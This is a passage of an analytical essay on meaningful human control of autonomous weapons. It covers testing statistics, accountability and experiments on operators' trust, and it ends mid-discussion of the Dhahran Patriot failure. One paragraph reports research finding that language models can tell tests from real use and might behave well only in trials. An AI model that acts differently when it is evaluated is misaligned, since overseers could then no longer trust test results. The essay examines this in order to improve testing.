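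Umbrello is too optimistic in concluding that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic when both levels are in place. He concedes that ground weapons in fast-changing surroundings may face situations that the operational plan does not cover, and he relies on designers to understand a system that its users do not understand. If the system uses a neural network, the designers may not understand it either, which would leave the organisation with no such knowledge to distribute.

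### Scoring a state's understanding

Nayak and colleagues try to turn these ideas into a number. Their method covers only cyber weapons used by states, but its treatment of understanding would apply more widely. They score a system from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The total is

*MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A*

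where the letters stand for the five scores in that order. For understanding, a state receives 0 if no document describes the system's behaviour before deployment, 0.5 if documents specify its capabilities but nobody has analysed its emergent behaviour, and 1 if they describe its behaviour across all the conditions of intended use. This is a measure of how completely the state has documented the behaviour envelope. A state could score 1 with a system that nobody can explain, and with operators who have never opened the file.

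The pass mark rises with the probability that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that probability is 0.85, and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. None of the eleven past operations that Nayak and colleagues scored came close. The best, the Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure known as Volt Typhoon, received 0.70 for understanding and 0.66 overall. A system with full marks on everything else could reach 0.875 overall with only 0.5 for understanding, so they also require a separate check on each score.

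They describe the weights as illustrative, and they drew the scores from public reports, which may leave out what a state's own files contain. The only system that passed was an imaginary defensive one, which they scored at 0.91. Three instances of a language model scored it independently at between 0.80 and 0.82, below the lower pass mark. The method is better at showing that documentation is missing than at certifying that a state understands its weapon.

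### Who answers for the whole

One objection is that if everyone knows only a part, nobody answers for the whole. After a strike on a trawler, the designer can say that the testers should have caught the fault, the testers can say that nobody asked for trials at sea, and the commander can say that the manual contained no warning. Trabucco calls this the problem of "many hands". She wants people to exercise judgement at every stage of a weapon's life, but she does not claim that this adds up to meaningful control.

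Some recent proposals replace "control" with "command". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control concerns the execution of orders. They think "control" suits simple machines under close direction. Under "mission command", a leader states the intent and the limits and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. That settles who is accountable, but such trust depends on a shared understanding of the mission, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several of the principles of mission command only in some contexts. The munition does not understand its commander's intent at all, so whoever commands it needs to know what it will do without that understanding.

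Devitt (2023) takes more account of this in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. She models her "advance control directives" on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would work with an autonomous system extensively in development, exercises and simulation, then settle in advance what it may do. Simulators could slow down a system that acts too fast for people to follow, and speed up one that spends weeks doing almost nothing. Commanders would not have to decide in the middle of an attack, but they would have to learn much more beforehand.

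The tracing condition provides the best reply to the objection. An organisation can leave the code with the engineers and the trial data with the testers, provided that for each attack it names one person who accepts responsibility for the result and knows enough to be fairly held responsible. Someone who signed for the strike but had no means of foreseeing it would only be a scapegoat. For the munition, that person is most naturally the commander, because she is the first in the chain to have both the weapon and the map of the port in front of her. She needs the error rate, the conditions in which the testers measured it, a short account of what causes the errors, and someone who is obliged to answer her questions, but not the tolerance of each library entry. If the engineers cannot tell her what triggers the neural-network version, naming her as responsible does not give her that knowledge,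 and she has to keep the weapon away from places unlike the test range.

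## Whether testing can establish what a weapon will do

The view that operators need to understand only the behaviour envelope assumes that somebody can establish it. The designers of the neural-network version of the munition cannot say what triggers it, so testers have to fly the weapon and record what it strikes. What they can learn depends on how many flights they make, and where.

### How much a clean record proves

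Suppose a weapon strikes a wrong target with probability *p* on each flight, and one flight does not affect another. The chance of *n* flights without a wrong strike is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, and by convention they treat a chance below 5 per cent as surprising. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

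*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean flights the bound is 0.99 per cent, enough to support a claim of "below 1 per cent". Supporting "below 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 clean flights. The 95 per cent confidence level describes the method, not the probability that the weapon is safe. If the true rate were 1 per cent, about one in twenty series of 300 flights would still be clean by luck.

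The munition made four wrong strikes in 200 test flights, a rate of 2 per cent. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 4.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 50 launches is about 90 per cent, compared with 64 per cent at the observed rate. A cautious commander would plan with the higher figure, and can do so without knowing anything about the software.

The bound also covers failures that nobody has imagined, provided they are as likely in the trials as in use. *Known Unknowns*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2021), argues that autonomous systems are liable to failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The bound partly answers this argument, because testers can put an upper limit on the failure rate without foreseeing what the failures will be. UNIDIR also describes a paradox about responsibility. It may be impossible to blame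 anyone for a technical failure that nobody could specifically anticipate, yet everyone knows that all such systems fail and so has reason to expect harm. A numerical bound makes that expectation definite enough for a commander to weigh.

But the formula assumes that the trials are independent, and software tests can easily violate this assumption. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will pass the same test 300 times if it passes once, so 300 repetitions amount to one trial. Flights on the same day share weather and transmitters. If these conditions decide the outcome, 300 flights without a failure spread over 30 days count as only 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

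Testers can also mislead themselves by testing one version after another until one passes. Suppose a manufacturer submits twenty versions of the software, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent on each flight, and the army accepts any version that completes 300 flights without a failure. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. The army therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one it bought.

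Nobody will destroy 30,000 munitions to test a single design. Testers can instead fly recoverable copies without warheads or simulate millions of flights. But a simulated flight is useful evidence only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the munition's errors, and nobody knows what caused its four wrong strikes.

### One accuracy figure for two places

The formula's other assumption is that testers draw their trials from the conditions of use. An illustrative example shows how much depends on it. A system for recognising military vehicles is right 98 per cent of the time in desert and 60 per cent of the time in towns. The testers use a mix of 90 per cent desert scenes and 10 per cent town scenes, and it scores

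0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2 per cent.

The army then sends it to a region where 30 per cent of the scenes are desert and 70 per cent are in towns, and its accuracy becomes

0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 60 = 71.4 per cent.

When the mix changes, errors rise from about 6 in 100 to about 29 in 100, although the software is the same. More testing on the original mix would only have measured the 94.2 per cent accuracy more precisely. An operator needs separate accuracy figures for desert and town, because a single combined figure does not define the weapon's performance envelope. With both figures, the operator could then estimate the accuracy for any mixture of the two.

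The figure for towns is also likely to be less certain. If the testers used 1,000 scenes, only 100 were in towns, and 60 correct answers out of 100 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 50 to 70 per cent. Testing in proportion to where an army expects to fight produces the least evidence about unexpected settings.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (Wood, 2024) makes a similar point with an ordinary rifle. The rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert, where a sandstorm can make it unreliable within the hour. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech will also get better results than a novice. Wood concludes that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user, and that no general score can be authoritative for all users.

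He uses this argument against critics who dismiss autonomous weapons as unreliable in general, and it succeeds against them. However, it also makes the capability view harder to put into practice, because testers have to cover different users as well as different places. If the manufacturer's engineers operate the weapon in trials, the results may overstate how well it will perform when conscripts maintain and launch it.

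Wood discusses radar-seeking missiles, which generally home in on the strongest source in their field of view and cannot tell civilian sources from military ones. When one hits a civilian transmitter, he says, it is misbehaving predictably, and the people who negligently used it there are at fault. That is fair if they knew, or could have known, what the missile responds to. But if no trial has exposed a limitation in an opaque weapon, nobody could have known to avoid using it where that limitation matters.

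In a 2020 study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel asked how predictable and understandable a military AI system should be, and how to assure this. According to UNIDIR, the study found that neither quality is static or universally measurable, because both depend partly on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. This is a reason to distrust any single certified level of predictability, but it does not rule out measuring a failure rate for a stated task, place and crew.

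Testers can be tempted to leave the surroundings out of a rating because that makes it simpler. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Letendre, 2020), an article that explains robotics to military lawyers, describes two American methods for rating a machine's autonomy. The first scores the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the machine's independence from people, but it is complicated and developers must keep refining it, which is a drawback for testers. The second ignores mission and environment and gives the machine a single level from zero to three. Neither method measures reliability, but a tester or buyer who wants a reliability figure must also choose whether to account for the surroundings. A figure that ignores them omits what changed when the vehicle-recognition system moved from desert to town. Letendre advises lawyers to ask engineers how the system's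 autonomy varies with mission and environment, and how they tested it.

### How testers learn which conditions matter

A real test plan might cover five kinds of terrain, such as desert and town, along with four kinds of weather, three seasons, and day and night, which makes 120 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent in each combination would take 36,000 trials without an error. Even that plan omits camouflage, damaged vehicles and the age of the sensor, so testers have to decide which conditions to leave out.

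Knowing how the weapon works makes it much easier to choose test conditions. The munition responds only to radar pulses, so its testers can ignore the season and the time of day, except where these affect who is transmitting, and use their flights to test different mixtures of emitters. Testers who do not know what a neural network responds to have no comparable reason to rule out any condition. They can sample conditions widely at random, check for failures already found in similar weapons, or ask people to try to defeat the network. Each method will find some failures, but it is hard to know which failures remain.

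*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that did much worse when conditions changed. The program had performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, and that it had been "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

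The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate of its accuracy, not the result of an earlier test. Such an estimate may not warn users that a weapon has left its envelope. An instruction such as "attack only when confidence exceeds 85 per cent" would have given little protection, because the program's recognition and its confidence estimate both failed. Testers can check whether answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten, but only in the conditions they try.

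Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had all changed together, so testers could not tell from the score alone which change had lowered it. To find out, they would have to vary them one at a time or look inside the program. The shortage of data is also hard to fix, because pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles from many angles are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians. Developers therefore generate artificial images. If they use the same generator for the training and test images, a flaw in it will affect both, and the test will not reveal it.

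US Marines found another kind of failure in a DARPA system built to detect people approaching a squad. They spent six days walking around in front of it to supply data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach it unseen, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*.

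Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023, and it indicates even less about the systems of 2026. But it still shows how much a test's outcome depends on the choice of trials. The system had learned to recognise people walking, so another week of Marines walking normally would probably have produced an excellent score. Somebody who knew what it had learned could have predicted that a somersault would defeat it, but the Marines found the weakness in a day by trying things, without access to the code. Defenders of the capability view can fairly count this as a success for testing from outside, provided that the testers include people who want the system to fail.

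### Why the envelope moves

An enemy has the same freedom as the Marines, and uses it after the trials are over. A failure rate averaged over ordinary scenes does not predict performance against someone who deliberately picks the worst scene. A Ukrainian weapon maker named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". That is a sensible description of the conditions in which the targeting works, but the enemy controls whether his vehicles are camouflaged, and may need only nets and paint to take them outside those conditions.

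Software updates also change the envelope, because the 200 flights tested only the version that flew them. If an engineer adds one radar to the munition's library, another engineer can read the change and show that every other entry works as before, so only the new entry needs fresh trials. Retraining a network, however, may alter its response to anything. Testers can replay all their old recordings through the new version and look for differences. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it cannot reveal new errors on signals that nobody recorded. Flying 300 fresh trials after each monthly update would take 3,600 flights a year. The army may prefer to update less often, but the enemy will keep adapting between updates.

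Weapons that pass their tests separately may also fail when used together. UNIDIR warns that hidden interactions between components or between systems can produce feedback loops, and considers these interactions more likely where systems rely on machine learning. Two hundred flights by single munitions are poor evidence of how twenty will behave when flown together. Adding backup systems to reduce the risk can make the whole system more complex or weaken the operator's oversight.

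Weapons that keep learning after they are fielded are the hardest to test. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by SIPRI and the ICRC, notes that critics call weapons that adapt their targeting through experience in the field "unpredictable by design". Copies of such a weapon come to behave differently as they meet different surroundings, so trials of one copy provide much weaker evidence about the rest. The usual remedy is to forbid such learning during a mission, as the December 2025 UN draft would largely do. Engineers can still collect recordings in the field, retrain the network at home and test the new version before issuing it.

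Some recent AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which creates another problem. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading language models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model with this ability might behave well in trials and differently in use. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those as tests too. Testers would have to make the trials indistinguishable from real missions, or examine the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

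The munition's software only compares pulses, so it is very different from a language model. Wood and colleagues rightly warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The finding matters most for weapons that might use a general-purpose model to plan an attack or choose among targets. A simpler recogniser can show a similar gap between testing and use by accident, if it has learned some peculiarity of the test range's transmitters and performs well only where they are present.

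### Keeping the envelope reliable

Defenders of the capability view can propose limiting a weapon to the conditions in which it was tested, so they need not claim that testing can cover every war. If the commander keeps the vehicle-recognition system out of towns, its accuracy is 98 per cent and the question of the right mixture no longer arises. A narrow task also reduces the number of combinations that testers must try, and limits on area and time reduce the harm from any failure they missed. These restrictions make the weapon less useful, especially against an enemy who learns to stay in towns.

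This approach has broad support. SIPRI and the ICRC found that experts who disagree about whether the law requires human judgement all accept that users must control the weapon's settings, its surroundings and its interaction with people. UNIDIR concluded in 2021 that autonomy limited to particular tasks and conditions could be feasible and lawful.

When a task is narrow, operators can also notice errors without seeing the code. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, a US Air Force general, says that with narrow uses people can still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, and can check the AI's work. A 2025 Air Force exercise called DASH-2 suggests how much checking this may involve. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI Writes Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that human staff produced three plans for striking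 a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Even if all ten had worked and counted as independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 26 per cent. Staff can discard a bad plan before anyone acts on it, but the munition's operator sees its choice of target only after the dive, if at all.

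Testing can continue during a war, under the actual conditions of use. Suppose an army withdraws the munition for investigation if any 30 launches produce three or more wrong strikes. If the true rate is still 2 per cent, a set of 30 launches will trigger this rule by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 10 per cent, about 59 per cent of such sets will trigger it. A stricter rule would detect the increase more often but would also produce more false alarms. Under any such rule, the army learns from strikes on the wrong targets, so wartime monitoring can supplement trials but is a poor substitute for them.

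It also works only if somebody finds out what each munition hit. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent, and cut the team that assesses civilian casualties for American forces in the Middle East from ten people to one. A force that doesn't investigate its strikes may count mistaken ones as successes, which would make its measured failure rate lower than the true one.

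In fixed conditions, testers can predict how often a weapon will fail without anyone understanding why, just as doctors could predict aspirin's effects before anyone knew how it worked. Predicting failures without understanding them is much harder when conditions change, because the old failure rates do not show which changes matter. Someone must then either understand the weapon well enough to judge whether those rates still apply, order new trials, or decide not to deploy it.

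Even with a clear instruction such as "do not use in towns", the operator must decide whether to use the weapon at a village of twelve houses beside a military depot. The answer depends on what causes the errors in towns. If walls and parked cars hide parts of the vehicles, the village may be as bad as a city. If the cause is heat from many buildings, the village may be nearly as safe as the desert.

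## Whether knowing how a machine works makes people better at supervising it

Knowing what causes the errors in towns would help the operator at the village beside the depot decide better, if she used that knowledge well. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people use such knowledge well, mostly with students or paid volunteers, and the results are mixed. People who knew how a control panel was connected worked it much better than those who had memorised the steps. But people who could see every number in a pricing formula missed its worst mistake more often than those who could not.

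### Learning a control panel by rote or by its connections

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) describes a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Forty people learned to operate a small panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights, built for the study. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. They learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for breakdowns. Half of them just memorised the steps. The other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. In the diagram, power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the operator chose which accumulator would feed the weapon. This group had to pass a quiz on the diagram before learning the same procedures.

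The diagram group learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the rote group, and later carried out a correct procedure in 80 per cent of tests, against 67 per cent. The gap was widest where people could improve on their instructions. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some procedures inefficient, and a week later the diagram group took the short cut 48 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for the rote group. However, studying the diagram took about 1,140 seconds and saved only about 760 seconds in learning the ten procedures.

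Knowing how the device worked also led to a mistake. The diagram group more often decided that the device could not work and reported a breakdown without ever pressing the firing button. The published proportions imply that they did this about 49 times, compared with about 15 for the rote group. People who can reason about a machine may rely on their reasoning when a quick check would have shown that it was wrong.

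In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first pass through the breakdowns, those with the diagram needed about nine actions per problem and those without it needed 23. Some without it complained that the device was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. By their last pass, both groups needed about eight. This supports Wood's view that an experienced handler doesn't need an explanation of the mechanism. But these people learned by trial and error on a panel they could restart as often as they liked, which is impossible with the radar-seeking munition.

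In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) then asked which part of the diagram had helped. He taught some people the connections between the controls and the components, without the *Star Trek* story. Others read about the weapon's imaginary physics, including antimatter and "energon rings", but nothing about the controls. People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions per problem, with or without the story. Those who had read only the physics needed 17.7, and those who had read neither needed 24.3. The story and its physics made no statistically significant difference. With five people in each of the last two groups, Kieras could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the connections clearly mattered more.

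For the munition, functional understanding corresponds to the connections, and radar theory to the energon rings. Kieras did not test anything like source code, but his results give no reason to expect that an operator would need it.

Kieras and Bovair add that such knowledge helps only if the user has to infer something that the instructions do not cover, which is why people can use a telephone without knowing how the exchange works. An operator who launches the munition only over dry, open country, as the testers did, is much like the telephone user, but one sent to the fishing port has to infer what the instructions leave out. However, participants in these experiments only had to work out how to fire the weapon, not whether firing it was wise.

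### Learning when an automated aid will be wrong

Supervising a machine means judging when to rely on it. Researchers call relying on it too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students looked at 226 slides of the countryside at Fort Sill, an American army post, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some had an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Misuse was about twice as common as disuse, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13, and it was more common at every level of reliability.

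*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, reports three studies that used the same kind of task with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

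This is the best experimental support for Wood's warning that explanations make people overconfident. It applies to short accounts of why a machine fails as well as to elaborate explanation software, so it counts against functional understanding too. Knowing the reason for an error can make it seem excusable without helping anyone spot the next one. *Trust in automation*, a review by John Lee and Katrina See, and *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer's 2023 study of military teams of people and machines, both treat the goal as appropriate trust rather than more trust. An operator who hears that the munition confuses civilian radars with military ones should trust it less at the port and no less in the desert. The explanation has done harm if it merely reassures her that the designers understand the problem.

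Users can also learn where a system fails without hearing any reasons. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a game in which workers recruited online checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation each time. A worker who accepted correct advice earned 4 cents, and one who accepted wrong advice lost 16. The worker could also pay nothing and earn nothing by having the computer work out the answer. If *q* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting the advice is worth

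4*q* − 16(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 16 cents,

so it pays only when *q* is above 80 per cent. The workers could not tell a defective object by looking at it. To earn money they had to learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

On average, the workers did learn to recognize when Marvin would fail. One worker had a version of Marvin that failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and grasped the full rule only after about 45 rounds. Workers scored higher when one simple condition described the failures than when two did, and they generally scored lower when the objects had more features. They also learned better when Marvin always failed under the condition than when it failed only some of the time.

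These results suggest that practice can teach people a behaviour envelope, provided that its edges are simple and users can see the features that define them. A neural network may not meet the second condition, because its failures may depend on details of a pulse that no operator can see. Learning through practice also involves making mistakes. The worker learned about blue circles by accepting wrong advice about them and seeing the result at once, whereas the munition's operator would have to hit a trawler and then hear about it. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of their workers to remove careless ones, which may make learning look easier than it is.

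A sensible alternative is for developers to find the pattern and tell users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls these statements "behavior descriptions", details of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Telling the worker that "Marvin fails on small circles" would have prevented most of her losses. The separate accuracy figures for desert and town give operators the same kind of information about the vehicle-recognition system.

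### Seeing inside the model

The clearest test of whether seeing a model's inner workings helps people catch its mistakes used apartment prices in New York. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments had sold for, most of them with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, including the dollar value it gave each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Participants who had a model all saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the model was presented.

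People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at using its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model about as closely as people who saw an eight-feature model with its workings hidden, although they would have done better on average by copying its predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the formula had the information needed to notice this, yet they corrected the price less than people who could not see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the American average, produced the same result.

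Two changes to the procedure helped. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people who had seen the formula in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula had overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked the unusual apartments.

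So the participants had lacked knowledge about the case, not the model. An equivalent note for the munition's operator, "there is a harbour in this box", would probably help her more than a display of the tolerances for every library entry. The comparison is limited because the participants were laypeople who received a flat payment, with nothing extra for catching a mistake, and because there were few unusual apartments, one of which had no true price. But a simple formula is about as easy to read as the inside of a machine can be, so if people overlook its consequences, they are unlikely to do better with a weapon's source code.

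### Showing intentions and uncertainty

Military researchers have mostly tested a different kind of transparency. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model with three levels, none of which includes code or parameters. At the first level, a machine's display shows its goals, its plan and what it is doing now. At the second, the display also shows the reasoning behind the plan, including the constraints factored into it. At the third, it adds what the machine predicts will happen and how uncertain that prediction is.

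In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a fallback. Its recommendation was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display added levels, participants made better choices and trusted the agent more, without reporting a heavier workload or taking longer to respond. A later systematic review led by Koen van de Merwe also found that transparency tended to improve performance and situational awareness without adding to workload.

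These results are compatible with the apartment experiments. Mercado's participants saw reasons specific to their mission, which they could compare with what they knew of the commander's wishes. The apartment formula applied to every possible case, and people had to work out what it implied for an unusual one. However, each of Mercado's displays included everything in the previous one, so the experiment shows the value of adding information but not how much displaying uncertainty would help on its own.

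DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tested explanations of learned models on many kinds of users and tasks. In their retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. These findings are more encouraging than the apartment results, but users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that explanations help, since Dzindolet's students would presumably have preferred their explanation too.

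A display of this kind helps the supervisor of a ship's gun, who can see that the system has classified an approaching aircraft as a missile, and with what level of confidence. The munition's operator could see such information only before launch. It might include the types of radar on the list, the planned search area, the expected chance of a strike and a warning that nobody has tested the weapon near the sea. The warning is the most valuable of these, but it is possible only if someone recorded where the trials took place. Ioana Puscas's 2022 paper for UNIDIR on human-machine interfaces treats the interface and the operator's training together as parts of human control.

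### General knowledge of AI

Armed forces could also teach operators about AI in general. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how such knowledge relates to reliance on AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

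Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, experience and familiarity. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If they are right, a one-day course on AI might make operators more inclined to defer to a machine than they would be with no course.

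The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn could not assign people an AI background at random, so those with high scores may have differed in other ways. Few people scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. People should also change their answers when the advice is correct, so a lower rate of changing answers is not always better. Above all, general knowledge of AI is different from knowledge of a particular weapon. Someone who can explain how neural networks learn may not know that the munition reacts to marine radars. A fisherman could guess this if he knew that the weapon homes in on radar, even if he had never heard of a neural network.

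Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, wrong advice misled the cadets 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When they counted only the rounds when the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

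The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but that may not be why wrong advice misled them less. In the adjusted comparison, a person's AI background did not significantly predict whether wrong advice misled them, while being at West Point did. The cause could be military training, the kind of person who becomes a cadet, or more effort on a task close to their future work. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the civilians came from nine countries.

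Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI, because anyone who kept their first answer counted as rejecting the advice. Four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right.

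The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still under test. Civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two. A sentence about testing describes a behaviour envelope very crudely, but the cadets used it without learning anything about how the adviser worked. This result counts in favour of the capability view.

### From students to operators

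Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from when people received the information. Kieras and Bovair's diagram group studied it until they could pass a quiz, before using it to solve problems. The apartment formula appeared on the screen while people were trying to do something else. This favours briefly teaching operators how the weapon works during training, and reserving the display during action for information about the particular case. Making people commit to their own judgement first also seems to help, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best remedies for automation bias lead people to check the machine's output independently.

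The findings on trust are harder to reconcile. Dzindolet's explanation led students to rely on aids they should not have relied on, whereas Mercado's participants became both more trusting and more accurate. This may be because Mercado's displays gave people something to check on each mission. If so, operators who are told why a weapon fails should always also be told where and under what conditions it fails, and its error rate there.

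Combat differs from all these tasks in ways that probably make supervision worse. A tired soldier under fire has more to deal with than a student looking at slides, and may have a superior waiting for the strike. The machine's errors are also rarer. Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was wrong about half the time, which gives people reason to stay alert, while the munition struck a wrong target in only 2 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be less likely to notice a rare error by a machine with an excellent test record. But professional operators get far more practice than volunteers in a session lasting minutes, and the West Point results suggest that military samples may do better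 than civilian ones.

The sizes of the effects are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in war. The reasons behind them are more likely to apply there, since soldiers also remember a few connections more easily than a long list of steps and overlook things when a screen is crowded.

None of these experiments tested whether operators who already know a weapon's behaviour envelope make better decisions if they also know how it finds its targets. An army could test this by giving one group of operators the munition's error rates and trial conditions, and a second group the same information plus three sentences on how the weapon finds its targets. Both groups would then choose search areas on maps that included ports, airfields and other places where nobody had tested the weapon. If 30 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second chose an unsafe area, about 120 operators in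 each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A third group, with access to the code and an engineer to explain it, would show whether programming detail helped further.

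## What accidents and wartime use show about operators' knowledge

Accidents are a rougher test than such an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned the crews to different training. But they involve real weapons and trained soldiers, and investigators can sometimes establish what a crew did not know and who else knew it. The best-documented cases involve air-defence systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces use such systems. It lists a functional understanding of the weapon, including its known weaknesses, as one of three conditions for meaningful human control.

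### The drifting clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The US Army's Patriot system, which combines a radar, a control station and launchers, was there to stop such missiles, but nobody fired a Patriot at this one. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

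When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next. It then processed radar returns only from that region, called the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The internal clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds using registers that held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the result was always slightly too small, and the error grew with the count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it had reached 0.3433 seconds:

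0.3433 ÷ 3,600,000 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

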